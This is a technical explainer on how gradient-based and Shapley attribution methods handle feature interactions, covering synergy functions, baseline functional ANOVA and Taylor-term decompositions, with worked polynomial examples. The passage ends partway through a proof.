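# How gradient-based attribution methods account for interactions: synergy functions, Taylor terms and functional ANOVA

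## What does an attribution score say when features act together?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output on one particular input. The model is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters that maps a list of numbers to one or more numbers. Each entry of the input list is a feature, such as a pixel's brightness or a patient's blood pressure. An explanation concerns one output at a time, such as an image classifier's score for the label "fireboat". That output is a function $F$ of $n$ features, with the value $F(x)$ at the input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. An attribution gives each feature $i$ a score $a_i$ for its share of the output.

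Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, computed such scores for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the high-scoring pixels clustered on what seemed to be lesions. They also scored the words in questions that another network classified by answer type. The name "charles" pushed that network towards the yes/no answer type, which is an undesirable correlation for a question classifier to rely on.

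Giving each feature one number is convenient, but it leaves no obvious place for an effect that two features have only in combination. The same three researchers acknowledged in their conclusion that their work, like other work up to then, had not addressed interactions between features. Yet those interactions are part of the output, so any score they compute must handle them in some way.

A feature's share can only be defined relative to a baseline $b = (b_1, \dots, b_n)$, a reference input whose feature values stand for "feature absent". The usual baseline is an all-black picture for images and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical code. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by noting that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause. The choice of baseline matters a good deal, and zero can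 be an arbitrary one. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points this out for linear models with features such as height and weight. A person of average height gets a height score of zero against an average baseline, but generally a quite different score against a baseline of zero height.

With a baseline in hand one can ask that the scores add up:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = F(x) - F(b).$$

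This property is called completeness, also known as "summation to delta" or, in game theory, "efficiency". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) argue in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that completeness gives the individual scores a meaning, so that a score of 2 means the feature moved the output by 2. This matters most when the size of the output is important, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums, and less when only the top label is needed.

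### Three ways to compute a score

Two of the three methods below use partial derivatives. The partial derivative $\partial F/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. For a neural network, one forward and one backward pass give the partial derivatives for all features, which is a large part of the appeal of gradient-based methods.

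Gradient×Input takes the derivative at the input and multiplies it by the feature's distance from the baseline:

$$a_i = (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

It measures how much feature $i$ would have changed the output if the slope at $x$ had held all the way from $b_i$ to $x_i$. The original version multiplies the slope by $x_i$, which is the same as using a baseline of zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) reports that this version was first meant to make pictures of attributions look sharper.

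The slope at the input can be a poor measure of a feature's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ for positive $z$ and zero otherwise. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, then stays flat. The derivative at 2 is zero, so Gradient×Input gives the feature a score of zero even though it accounts for the whole increase.

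Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed instead, replaces the slope at the input by the average slope along the straight line from $b$ to $x$:

$$a_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + t(x-b)\bigr)\,dt.$$

Integrated gradients measures how much of the output change accumulates through feature $i$ as all features move together from baseline to input, each having covered the same fraction of its distance at any moment. In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in output. Completeness holds in general because the integrands add up to the rate at which $F$ changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives $F(x) - F(b)$. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates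 the integral. Between 20 and 300 points were enough to come within 5% in most of the 2017 experiments, though the translation network needed up to 1,000.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint cost among the players who ran it up. Write $N$ for the set of all features, and $x_S$ for the input with every feature outside the set $S$ put back to its baseline value. Then

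$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[F(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - F(x_S)\bigr].$$

The factorials count the orders in which the features can be switched, one at a time, from their baseline values to their input values. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when feature $i$ switches, taken over all $n!$ orders. In every order the changes for all the features add up to $F(x) - F(b)$, so the Shapley values do too.

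Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version Baseline Shapley to distinguish it from versions that remove features in other ways and can give very different scores. It needs no derivatives, so unlike IG it also works for models such as ensembles of decision trees. But it can take too much computation to calculate exactly. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and 10,000! orders are far too many to run through, so one has to sample the orders.

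IG and the Shapley value are therefore complete, but Gradient×Input is not. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) lists this difference between IG and Gradient×Input in a table of axioms. The paper also describes a restricted class of networks for which a complete score takes no more computation than one gradient evaluation. Outside such special cases, Gradient×Input is faster than the complete methods but does not guarantee completeness.

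### Sums are easy, products are not

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the easy case with two investments. A model predicts the capital after ten years as $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, and the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first fund and 1,000 into the second. The predicted total is 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 come from the first fund and 10,000 from the second. This split is unambiguous, and all three methods return it when the baseline is zero.

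The same holds when $F$ is additive, meaning that it is a constant plus a sum of functions $g_i(x_i)$ of one feature each. Switching feature $i$ from baseline to input then changes the output by $g_i(x_i) - g_i(b_i)$, whatever values the other features have. IG and the Shapley value both give that amount as the score. Gradient×Input is guaranteed to do so only if each $g_i$ is a straight line, as the ReLU example showed. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) states more generally that, for a smooth enough model, any method that satisfies three common axioms, including completeness, equals Gradient×Input plus a remainder that vanishes when the model is linear.

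The function $F = x_1x_2$ equals 1 at the input $(1,1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$. Switching on either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so whichever feature is switched on second appears to account for the whole increase. We can still credit each feature with half because the two play the same role in $F$, but that split is a convention about fairness and does not follow from any measurement of $F$.

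*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives a slightly larger example. Its toy model scores a scene as a study room by the formula $3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$, where each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 if not. With all three objects present, the output is 5. The 3 comes from the book alone, while the 2 depends on all three objects and disappears if any one of them is removed. Occlusion-1, which scores each object by how much the output drops when it is removed, therefore gives the book 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2, for a total of 9 when the output is only 5. The Shapley value splits the 2 equally, giving the book $3\tfrac{2}{3}$ and the other two $\tfrac{2}{3}$ each.

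Symmetry does not always help, either. For $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, the output is 1. IG attributes all of it to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$ along the straight line from the baseline and so alone determines the output. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Both sets of scores sum to 1, as completeness requires. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed IG, admit that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

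### Splitting the function before splitting the credit

One way to make the problem more tractable is to separate two jobs that an attribution method does in one go. First write $F$ as a list of effects, some belonging to single features and some to groups. Then decide how to share each group's effect among its members. Statisticians have long had a tool for the first job, functional ANOVA (fANOVA for short, from "analysis of variance"), whose roots *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) traces to work by Hoeffding in 1948 and Sobol' in 1969. It writes the function as

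$$F(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} f_S(x),$$

where the effect $f_S$ depends only on the features in $S$. With two features there are four effects: a constant $f_\emptyset$, a main effect for each feature, and an interaction effect $f_{\{1,2\}}$ for the pair. With $n$ features there are $2^n$.

The equation alone does not determine the effects, since one could put all of $F$ into the last effect and leave the others at zero. To fix the effects, one defines them from the smallest sets up. Let $F_S(x)$ be the output after one has removed every feature outside $S$. Then $f_S$ is $F_S$ minus the effects of all smaller sets inside $S$, so it contains only what those effects leave out. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, stress that such a decomposition always exists but is not in general unique. It can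 vary because a neural network has no setting for a missing feature, so one has to put something in its place, and different substitutes lead to different effects.

The interaction effect of $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ depends heavily on what removing a feature means. If it means setting the feature to the baseline 0, the constant and both main effects are zero and the interaction effect is 1. If it means averaging over the feature's possible values, with the two features independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the constant is the average output, 1/4, and each main effect and the interaction effect are also 1/4.

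Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three versions of fANOVA. Baseline fANOVA fixes the absent features at $b$, marginal fANOVA averages over their joint distribution in the data, and conditional fANOVA averages over their distribution given the features present. Baseline fANOVA treats absent features as the three scores above do, and its effects are also called "synergies".

### An example with two features

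A small polynomial is enough to set the three methods against one another:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_1x_2 + 2x_1^2x_2, \qquad x = (1,1), \qquad b = (0,0).$$

$F = 3 + 1 + 2 = 6$ at the input and $F = 0$ at the baseline, so the attributions from a complete method must sum to 6. The first term involves only $x_1$. The other two are zero when either feature is absent.

Gradient×Input multiplies each feature's partial derivative by its distance from the baseline. The partial derivatives are $3 + x_2 + 4x_1x_2$ for the first feature and $x_1 + 2x_1^2$ for the second, which equal 8 and 3 at $(1,1)$. Both distances are 1, so the scores are also 8 and 3.

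IG averages the same derivatives over the points $(t,t)$ for $t$ from 0 to 1. The first becomes $3 + t + 4t^2$, with average $3 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac43 = \tfrac{29}{6}$. The second becomes $t + 2t^2$, with average $\tfrac12 + \tfrac23 = \tfrac76$.

The Shapley value uses only four values of $F$: $F(0,0) = 0$, $F(1,0) = 3$, $F(0,1) = 0$ and $F(1,1) = 6$. If $x_1$ changes from 0 to 1 first, it adds 3 and $x_2$ then adds another 3. If $x_2$ changes first, it adds nothing and $x_1$ then adds 6. Averaging over the two orders gives $\tfrac92$ for $x_1$ and $\tfrac32$ for $x_2$.

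| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 29/6 | 7/6 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 9/2 | 3/2 | 6 |

Removing $x_1$ from the full input lowers the output by 6, removing $x_2$ lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 6. No pair of scores can match all three drops, because the scores would have to be 6 and 3 and also add up to 6. Ancona and colleagues proposed a general test of this kind, which a method passes if the scores of any group of features add up to the drop in output when that group is removed. They proved that the methods they compared, including Gradient×Input and IG, pass it for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly. Their intuitive explanation is that one number per feature leaves too few degrees of freedom to capture nonlinear interactions.

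Completeness rules out Gradient×Input, the first row of the table, but not IG or the Shapley value. Both must give $x_1$ the 3 units that come from $3x_1$, since that term is additive. The features produce the other 3 units together. The Shapley value splits these evenly, $\tfrac32$ each, while IG gives $\tfrac{11}{6}$ to $x_1$ and $\tfrac76$ to $x_2$. Gradient×Input assigns 8 units instead of 3, with 5 going to $x_1$ and 3 to $x_2$. Each method evidently puts its own weights on the terms $x_1x_2$ and $2x_1^2x_2$, and it remains to work out what those weights are and whether they are justified.

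## What is a synergy function, and which functional ANOVA is it?

In the running example, $F = 3x_1 + x_1x_2 + 2x_1^2x_2$, we can easily see which part of the output needs both features because the formula is short. A neural network's formula is far too long to read this way, but we can feed the network inputs and record its outputs. The synergy function gives the joint part using only these outputs. To compute it, we switch features between their baseline and input values and subtract what smaller groups of features already contribute.

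### Inclusion and exclusion

Start with every feature at its baseline value and move only feature $i$ to $x_i$. The output changes by

$$f_{\{i\}}(x) = F(x_{\{i\}}) - F(b).$$

This is the main effect of feature $i$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also call it a "synergy", even though it involves only one feature.

For a pair, move both features and subtract what each does by itself:

$$f_{\{i,j\}}(x) = F(x_{\{i,j\}}) - F(x_{\{i\}}) - F(x_{\{j\}}) + F(b).$$

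The last term has a plus sign because subtracting $F(x_{\{i\}})$ and $F(x_{\{j\}})$ takes the baseline output away twice. With three features one subtracts the three pairs, adds back the three single features and subtracts $F(b)$. For a general set $S$,

$$f_S(x) = F(x_S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} f_T(x) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,F(x_T), \qquad f_\emptyset = F(b).$$

The first expression defines the effects recursively, from small sets to large ones, and the second gives them directly. The two agree because each $F(x_T)$ in the second is the sum of the effects $f_L$ for all $L$ inside $T$. After this substitution, each $f_L$ with $L$ strictly inside $S$ appears once for every $T$ between $L$ and $S$, with a sign that alternates with the size of $T$. By the binomial theorem, these signs sum to $(1-1)^{|S|-|L|} = 0$, leaving only $f_S$.

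In the running example, we can compute the synergies from the same four outputs as the Shapley values. The synergy of $x_1$ is $3 - 0 = 3$, that of $x_2$ is $0 - 0 = 0$, and that of the pair is $6 - 3 - 0 + 0 = 3$. They add up to 6, the whole output.

These are the values at one input. With $b$ fixed, each synergy is a function of $x$. Here $f_{\{1\}} = 3x_1$, $f_{\{2\}} = 0$ and $f_{\{1,2\}} = x_1x_2 + 2x_1^2x_2$. The function being decomposed need not be a polynomial. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn work through a function of the form $\alpha + \beta x_1^2 + \gamma \sin x_2 + \delta x_1x_2^2$ with a zero baseline, and its four terms are its four synergies.

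Computing the synergy of a pair of features takes four evaluations of the model, however many other features there are. A set of ten features takes 1,024, and computing the synergies of all subsets of $n$ features takes $2^n$, which is too many for an image. For images, synergies are therefore mostly a theoretical tool for describing and comparing methods that need less computation.

### What makes an interaction pure

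Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call a function a pure interaction of the features in $S$ if it is zero whenever any feature in $S$ is at its baseline value, and if it varies in every feature of $S$ and in no other feature. For the empty set, a pure interaction is a constant. Every synergy $f_S$ is either a pure interaction of the features in $S$ or zero everywhere.

With a zero baseline, $x_1x_2$ is a pure interaction. With the baseline $(1,1)$ it is not, since setting $x_1$ to 1 leaves $x_2$, which is not zero. Rewriting the product around the new baseline gives

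$$x_1x_2 = 1 + (x_1 - 1) + (x_2 - 1) + (x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 1),$$

which has a constant, two main effects and a smaller interaction. So it makes no sense to ask whether a product "is" an interaction until one has chosen the baseline. The running example behaves in the same way. Keep $x = (1,1)$ but move the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(0, \tfrac12)$. The output at the baseline is still 0 and the output at the input is still 6, yet the main effect of $x_1$ rises from 3 to $4\tfrac12$ and the synergy of the pair falls from 3 to $1\tfrac12$.

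For a given baseline, however, there is only one way to write $F$ as a sum of pure interactions of different sets. If we apply the alternating formula for a set $S$ to both sides of such a sum, the left side becomes $f_S$ and the right side keeps only its term for $S$, so that term must be $f_S$. When the baseline is zero, we can therefore find the synergies of a polynomial by grouping its terms according to the features they contain.

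With a zero baseline and non-negative inputs, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, for which IG and the Shapley value gave different attributions, is zero whenever either feature is absent. Both main effects are therefore zero and the entire output is a synergy of the pair, so the two methods differed only in how they divided an interaction.

### Four axioms and a uniqueness proof

A decomposition into pure interactions is unique, but one could still ask why interaction scores should be pure in this sense. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn answer with axioms. They consider any method that assigns a score $I_S(F)$ to every set $S$ of features, for a given input and baseline, and ask four things of it:

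1. Completeness: the scores of all nonempty sets add up to $F(x) - F(b)$.
2. Null feature: if $F$ does not vary in some feature, every set that contains this feature gets a score of zero.
3. Linearity of zero-valued functions: if $I_S(G) = 0$, then $I_S(F + G) = I_S(F)$.
4. Baseline test for interactions: if $F(x_S)$ is constant in $x$, so that the features in $S$ change nothing while all others sit at baseline, then $I_S(F) = 0$.

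They prove that the synergy function is the only method that satisfies all four axioms. The third axiom is deliberately weaker than ordinary linearity. The synergy function is fully linear, since it is a sum of values of $F$ with fixed signs, but the proof doesn't need to assume this.

The proof first replaces $F$ with $F_S(x) = F(x_S)$, which depends only on the features in $S$. The difference $F - F_S$ is zero at every $x_S$, so its score for $S$ is zero by the baseline test. The third axiom then gives $I_S(F) = I_S(F_S)$, so it is enough to score $F_S$.

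If $S$ contains the single feature $i$, the null-feature axiom gives zero to every set with some other feature in it. Completeness then leaves $F(x_{\{i\}}) - F(b)$ for feature $i$. Now suppose the axioms have already fixed the scores of all sets with up to $k$ features, for every function, and take a set $T$ with $k+1$ features. In scoring $F_T$, sets that reach outside $T$ get zero, and the smaller sets inside $T$ have scores that are already settled. Completeness leaves one possible value for $T$ itself:

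$$I_T(F) = F(x_T) - F(b) - \sum_{\emptyset \ne S \subsetneq T} I_S(F_T).$$

This is the recursion from the start of the section, but the argument covers only nonempty sets. Completeness sums over the nonempty sets and puts no condition on the constant, so $f_\emptyset = F(b)$ is part of the definition.

The theorem's value depends mainly on the baseline test, the most debatable of the four axioms. For example, if $F = x_1x_2x_3$ with a zero baseline and the input $(1,1,1)$, features 1 and 2 don't change the output while feature 3 is at its baseline of zero, so the pair $\{1,2\}$ gets a score of zero. Someone whose data always has $x_3 = 1$ might object that in practice the model just multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$, so a score of zero for this pair is unreasonable. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn reply that a feature at its baseline value is absent, so an effect that needs feature 3 belongs to a set containing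 feature 3. That is reasonable if the baseline represents absence. They concede that some models may have no such baseline, and that baseline methods taken from game theory may then be unsuitable.

Other axioms lead to the same formula. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn mention two interaction scores, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap, that both reduce to it when they score sets of every size. The Shapley-Taylor index is based on symmetry and a rule for distributing interactions, while Faith-Shap is based mainly on a best-fit property. Faith-Shap's agreement is not very surprising, because its $2^n$ adjustable scores can reproduce the $2^n$ values $F(x_S)$ exactly, and only one choice of scores does so.

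### The same object in four other fields

For a fixed input $x$, the function $v(S) = F(x_S)$ assigns one number to each set $S$. Combinatorialists call the alternating sum of $v$ over the subsets of $S$ the Möbius transform of $v$, after a 1964 paper by Gian-Carlo Rota. Game theorists had the same formula slightly earlier, as John Harsanyi's dividend of 1963. In a cooperative game, $v(S)$ is the payoff that a coalition $S$ of players can secure, and the dividend is the part of this payoff that no smaller coalition inside $S$ accounts for. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn claim to be new in letting $x$ vary, which turns each dividend from a number into a function of continuous inputs. One can differentiate such a function or apply an attribution method to it, which is not possible with a single number.

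The effects in functional ANOVA come from the same recursion. Fumagalli and colleagues prove by induction that the effect $f_S$, evaluated at $x$, is always the Möbius transform of $v$, where $v(S)$ is now the output with the features outside $S$ removed. In baseline fANOVA this output is $F(x_S)$, so the effects are the synergy functions. The marginal and conditional versions use a different $v$, so their effects are different.

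The name "analysis of variance" fits baseline fANOVA rather badly, because the method decomposes a function but not its variance. In the classical version with independent features, each effect averages to zero over any of its own features, and different effects are uncorrelated, so the variance of $F$ splits into one variance per effect. Baseline fANOVA replaces the data distribution with a point mass at $b$ (a Dirac measure). The average of a function under a point mass is its value at that point, so "averages to zero over feature $i$" becomes "is zero when feature $i$ is at baseline", which is the first condition for a pure interaction. The variance split does not carry over, because the effects can be correlated. In the running example, $3x_1$ and $x_1x_2 + 2x_1^2x_2$ are correlated when the inputs are uniformly distributed over the unit square.

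Numerical analysts know the same decomposition as the anchored decomposition, with the baseline as the "anchor". Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2009), in *On decompositions of multivariate functions*, derive it and classical ANOVA from one general scheme. Let $P_j$ be an operation that removes the dependence on $x_j$, such that applying it twice changes nothing further and the order of different operations does not matter. Any function equals $P_jF + (1 - P_j)F$, the part without feature $j$ plus the rest. Doing this for two features in turn gives

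$$F = P_1P_2F + (1-P_1)P_2F + P_1(1-P_2)F + (1-P_1)(1-P_2)F,$$

which is the constant, the two main effects and the interaction. If $P_j$ sets $x_j$ to $b_j$, multiplying out the last term gives $F(x_1,x_2) - F(b_1,x_2) - F(x_1,b_2) + F(b_1,b_2)$, the synergy of the pair. If $P_j$ averages over $x_j$ instead, the same expansion gives classical ANOVA.

Kuo and colleagues also show that these decompositions are minimal. If there is any way to write $F$ as a sum in which no term depends on all the features in a set $Z$, then the effects of $Z$ and of every set containing $Z$ are zero for any choice of the operations $P_j$. So no baseline can create an interaction in an additive model, although changing the baseline can shift part of an existing interaction into the main effects, as it did above.

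The choice of anchor still matters in numerical work, where analysts usually keep only the effects of small sets so that they can approximate a function of many variables with less computation. Zhang, Choi and Karniadakis report in *Anchor Points Matter in ANOVA Decomposition* that this approximation converges exponentially fast for certain classes of functions, but that its error depends strongly on the anchor, and they develop a theory for finding the best one. The best anchor for approximation may not suit attribution, where the baseline has to represent absence whether or not it makes the large sets unimportant.

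### From differences to derivatives

So far a synergy is a combination of outputs, with no gradient in sight. The link to gradients needs only the fundamental theorem of calculus. For a single feature,

$$f_{\{i\}}(x) = F(x_{\{i\}}) - F(b) = \int_{b_i}^{x_i} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(t, b_{-i})\,dt,$$

where $b_{-i}$ means that all other features stay at baseline.

For two features, group the four outputs into two differences:

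$$f_{\{1,2\}}(x) = \bigl[F(x_1,x_2) - F(b_1,x_2)\bigr] - \bigl[F(x_1,b_2) - F(b_1,b_2)\bigr].$$

Each bracket is the change in output as $x_1$ moves from $b_1$ to its input value, first with $x_2$ present and then with $x_2$ absent. Write both as integrals of $\partial F/\partial x_1$. Their difference is an integral of the amount by which this slope changes when $x_2$ moves from $b_2$ to its input value, and that amount is itself an integral, of the slope's derivative in $x_2$. Hence

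$$f_{\{1,2\}}(x) = \int_{b_1}^{x_1}\!\int_{b_2}^{x_2} \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}(s,t)\,dt\,ds.$$

Repeating the step once per feature gives the general formula. With $S = \{i_1, \dots, i_k\}$,

$$f_S(x) = \int_{b_{i_1}}^{x_{i_1}}\!\!\cdots\int_{b_{i_k}}^{x_{i_k}} \frac{\partial^{k} F}{\partial x_{i_1}\cdots\partial x_{i_k}}(t_S,\, b_{-S})\;dt_{i_k}\cdots dt_{i_1}.$$

The synergy of $S$ is the mixed first derivative of $F$, taken exactly once with respect to each feature in $S$, integrated over the box between $b_S$ and $x_S$ with the remaining features at baseline. The formula holds whenever this derivative exists and is continuous on the box, even if $F$ has no Taylor series.

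In the running example, the derivative of $F$ in $x_2$ is $x_1 + 2x_1^2$, and differentiating again in $x_1$ gives $1 + 4x_1$. The integral over the unit square is

$$\int_0^1\!\int_0^1 (1 + 4x_1)\,dx_2\,dx_1 = 1 + 2 = 3,$$

in agreement with the value from inclusion and exclusion. The main effects come out right as well. With $x_2 = 0$ the slope in $x_1$ is 3 throughout, and with $x_1 = 0$ the slope in $x_2$ is 0.

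The synergy is also the average mixed derivative over the box, multiplied by the distances from baseline to input. In this example, the mixed derivative is 1 at the baseline, 5 at the input and 3 on average. Using only the mixed derivative at the input would give an interaction of 5, which is too high for much the same reason that Gradient×Input overshoots with first derivatives.

Because the synergy averages the mixed derivative between the baseline and the input, it can be zero even when the features interact. For $F = x_1^2x_2 - x_1x_2$ with a zero baseline, the mixed derivative is $2x_1 - 1$, which is negative for $x_1 < 1/2$ and positive for $x_1 > 1/2$. At the input $(1,1)$ the negative and positive parts cancel, so the synergy is zero there, though it is not zero at every input.

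The condition on the derivative matters for neural networks built from ReLU units, whose outputs have kinks. Griebel, Kuo and Sloan (2010) point out that even $\max(x - y, 0)$ has no mixed derivative except in a distributional sense, meaning as a generalised function that can put weight on a line. At $x = y = 1$ with a zero baseline, the four outputs give a synergy of $0 - 1 - 0 + 0 = -1$. Integrating the ordinary mixed derivative gives 0 instead, because that derivative is zero everywhere off the diagonal $x = y$ and the $-1$ comes entirely from the kink on the diagonal. In a network made only of linear layers and ReLU units, every interaction comes from the kinks, since the network is linear between them and its ordinary second derivatives vanish there. The definition by inclusion and exclusion is unaffected because it uses no derivatives.

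Griebel and colleagues show that the lower-order terms in the classical ANOVA of a function with a kink are typically smooth, because averaging over a variable smooths out the kink. Baseline fANOVA sets variables to their baseline values instead of averaging over them, so its effects can keep the kink. For example, setting $y$ to zero in $\max(x - y, 0)$ leaves $\max(x, 0)$, which still has a kink. This is a practical disadvantage for any method that differentiates the effects.

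### Pure, partial and full effects

A list of $2^n$ synergies is complete but nobody can read it, so explanation methods compress it. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three ways to do so for a single feature $i$, according to how much of the higher-order synergies goes into the score:

$$\text{pure: } f_{\{i\}}(x), \qquad \text{partial: } \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{f_S(x)}{|S|}, \qquad \text{full: } \sum_{S \ni i} f_S(x).$$

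The pure effect is the feature's effect on its own, $F(x_{\{i\}}) - F(b)$. The full effect is the Occlusion-1 score, $F(x) - F(x_{N\setminus\{i\}})$, because removing the feature from the complete input eliminates every synergy that includes it.

The partial effect is the Shapley value. If we switch features on one at a time, the synergy of $S$ enters the output when we switch on the last member of $S$. Each member is last in the same number of orders, so averaging over all orders gives each an equal share of the synergy.

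| Effect in the running example | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Partial | 9/2 | 3/2 | 6 |
| Full | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The pure effects leave out the 3 units that the features produce jointly, while the full effects count them twice. Only the partial effects are complete. However, computing an exact partial effect takes $2^n$ evaluations of the model, while a pure or full effect of one feature takes two.

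The same distinction applies to groups of features, which have both a joint effect and an interaction effect. The joint effect includes everything the group's members do, separately or together, while the interaction effect includes only what requires all of them. Fumagalli and colleagues give the example $F = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$. At the input $(1,1,1)$ with a zero baseline, each term contributes 1. The pure joint effect of features 1 and 2 is 3, from $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$, and the full joint effect is 4, because it also includes $x_1x_2x_3$. The pure interaction effect of the pair is 1 and the full one is 2. Partial interaction effects lie between these two values here, but the share of $x_1x_2x_3$ they credit to the pair depends on the interaction index.

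This also answers part of the objection to the baseline test. For $F = x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, the pure interaction of features 1 and 2 is 0, while their full interaction is 1. Someone who cares about the case where feature 3 is present can report the full interaction, which is still a sum of synergies.

### A sentence in which "but" changes sign

If a feature's higher-order synergies are large and opposite in sign to its main effect, its pure and full effects will have opposite signs. Fumagalli and colleagues found such a case in a sentiment model, a version of DistilBERT fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews. The model scores text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). They gave it a sentence they had written, "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", without the punctuation, and removed words by replacing them with the mask token.

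The full sentence scored about 0.81 and the sentence with every word hidden about 0.54, so the words together raised the score by roughly 0.28. Taken alone, "enjoyable" raised the score, while "bad", "but" and "acting" each lowered it. In the partial effects, "enjoyable" was more positive, "bad" and "acting" were less negative, and "but" became positive. In the full effects, "but" was still positive, as were most of the other words.

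The change of sign means that the synergies involving "but" together outweigh its negative pure effect. Partial interaction scores suggest that these synergies come from the pairs "bad" with "but" and "but" with "enjoyable", which both had strongly positive scores. This makes linguistic sense, since "but" after "bad" signals a change of verdict. Both numbers are correct, but a reader shown only the pure effect would conclude that the word counts against the film, while one shown only the Shapley value would conclude the opposite.

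However, the example is a single sentence that the researchers wrote themselves, and they did not measure the model's accuracy. The baseline, a text made up only of placeholders, is also a problem because the model rates it as fairly positive rather than neutral. Every pure effect is a difference from that score, so the negative sign of "acting" may be due as much to the baseline as to the word. Fumagalli and colleagues suggest that it may reflect a bias in the prediction.

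The experiment only masks words and uses no gradients. Eight words give $2^8 = 256$ masked versions of the sentence, and their scores determine every synergy and all three kinds of effect. IG would instead use gradients at points between the placeholder's numerical code and each word's. These points correspond to no text and masking does not produce them, so the scores IG would give "but" cannot be worked out from the 256 values.

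## What do Taylor terms show inside a single synergy?

In the running example, the pair's synergy is 3 at the input $(1,1)$. In the formula, $x_1x_2$ contributes 1 and $2x_1^2x_2$ contributes 2, but the four outputs used to compute the synergy give only the total. The derivatives of $F$ at the baseline give the two parts separately, and a Taylor expansion adds them up.

### Expanding around the baseline

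For a function of one feature, the Taylor series around $b$ is

$$F(x) = F(b) + F'(b)\,(x-b) + \tfrac12 F''(b)\,(x-b)^2 + \cdots,$$

where each derivative at the baseline multiplies a power of the distance from the baseline. With $n$ features there are also mixed derivatives, and these multiply products of powers. A degree vector $\kappa = (\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_n)$ lists the powers in one such product, and the Taylor term belonging to it is

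$$I(\kappa) = \frac{1}{\kappa_1!\cdots\kappa_n!}\;\cdot\;\frac{\partial^{\kappa_1+\cdots+\kappa_n}F}{\partial x_1^{\kappa_1}\cdots\partial x_n^{\kappa_n}}(b)\;\cdot\;(x_1-b_1)^{\kappa_1}\cdots(x_n-b_n)^{\kappa_n}.$$

The three factors are a coefficient, a derivative at $b$ and a product of powers. The factorials are there because differentiating $x_1^2$ twice gives 2, and the coefficient has to undo this. The vector of zeros gives $F(b)$, and the sum of all the terms is $F(x)$. The running example has only three nonzero terms:

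| $\kappa$ | Coefficient | Derivative at $b$ | Product of powers at $x$ | $I(\kappa)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| $(1,1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(2,1)$ | 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

A term involves the features whose entry in $\kappa$ is positive. Deng and colleagues call a term with one such feature a Taylor independent effect and a term with several a Taylor interaction effect. They add up all terms that involve exactly the same features. For a single feature this sum is the "generic independent effect", and for a larger set it is the "generic interaction effect". In the example, these sums equal the synergies: 3 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$, and $1 + 2 = 3$ for the pair.

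### Why the terms add up to the synergy

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the two always agree if $F$ equals its Taylor series around $b$. Write $\Omega_S$ for the set of degree vectors that are positive for every feature in $S$ and zero for all others. The claim is that

$$f_S(x) = \sum_{\kappa \in \Omega_S} I(\kappa).$$

The proof starts by evaluating the series at $x_T$, the input with every feature outside $T$ set to its baseline value. If a term involves a feature $i$ outside $T$, it now contains the factor $(b_i - b_i)^{\kappa_i} = 0$ and disappears. A term that involves only features in $T$ keeps exactly the value it had at $x$, since its derivative is taken at $b$ in either case. So

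$$F(x_T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T}\;\sum_{\kappa \in \Omega_L} I(\kappa).$$

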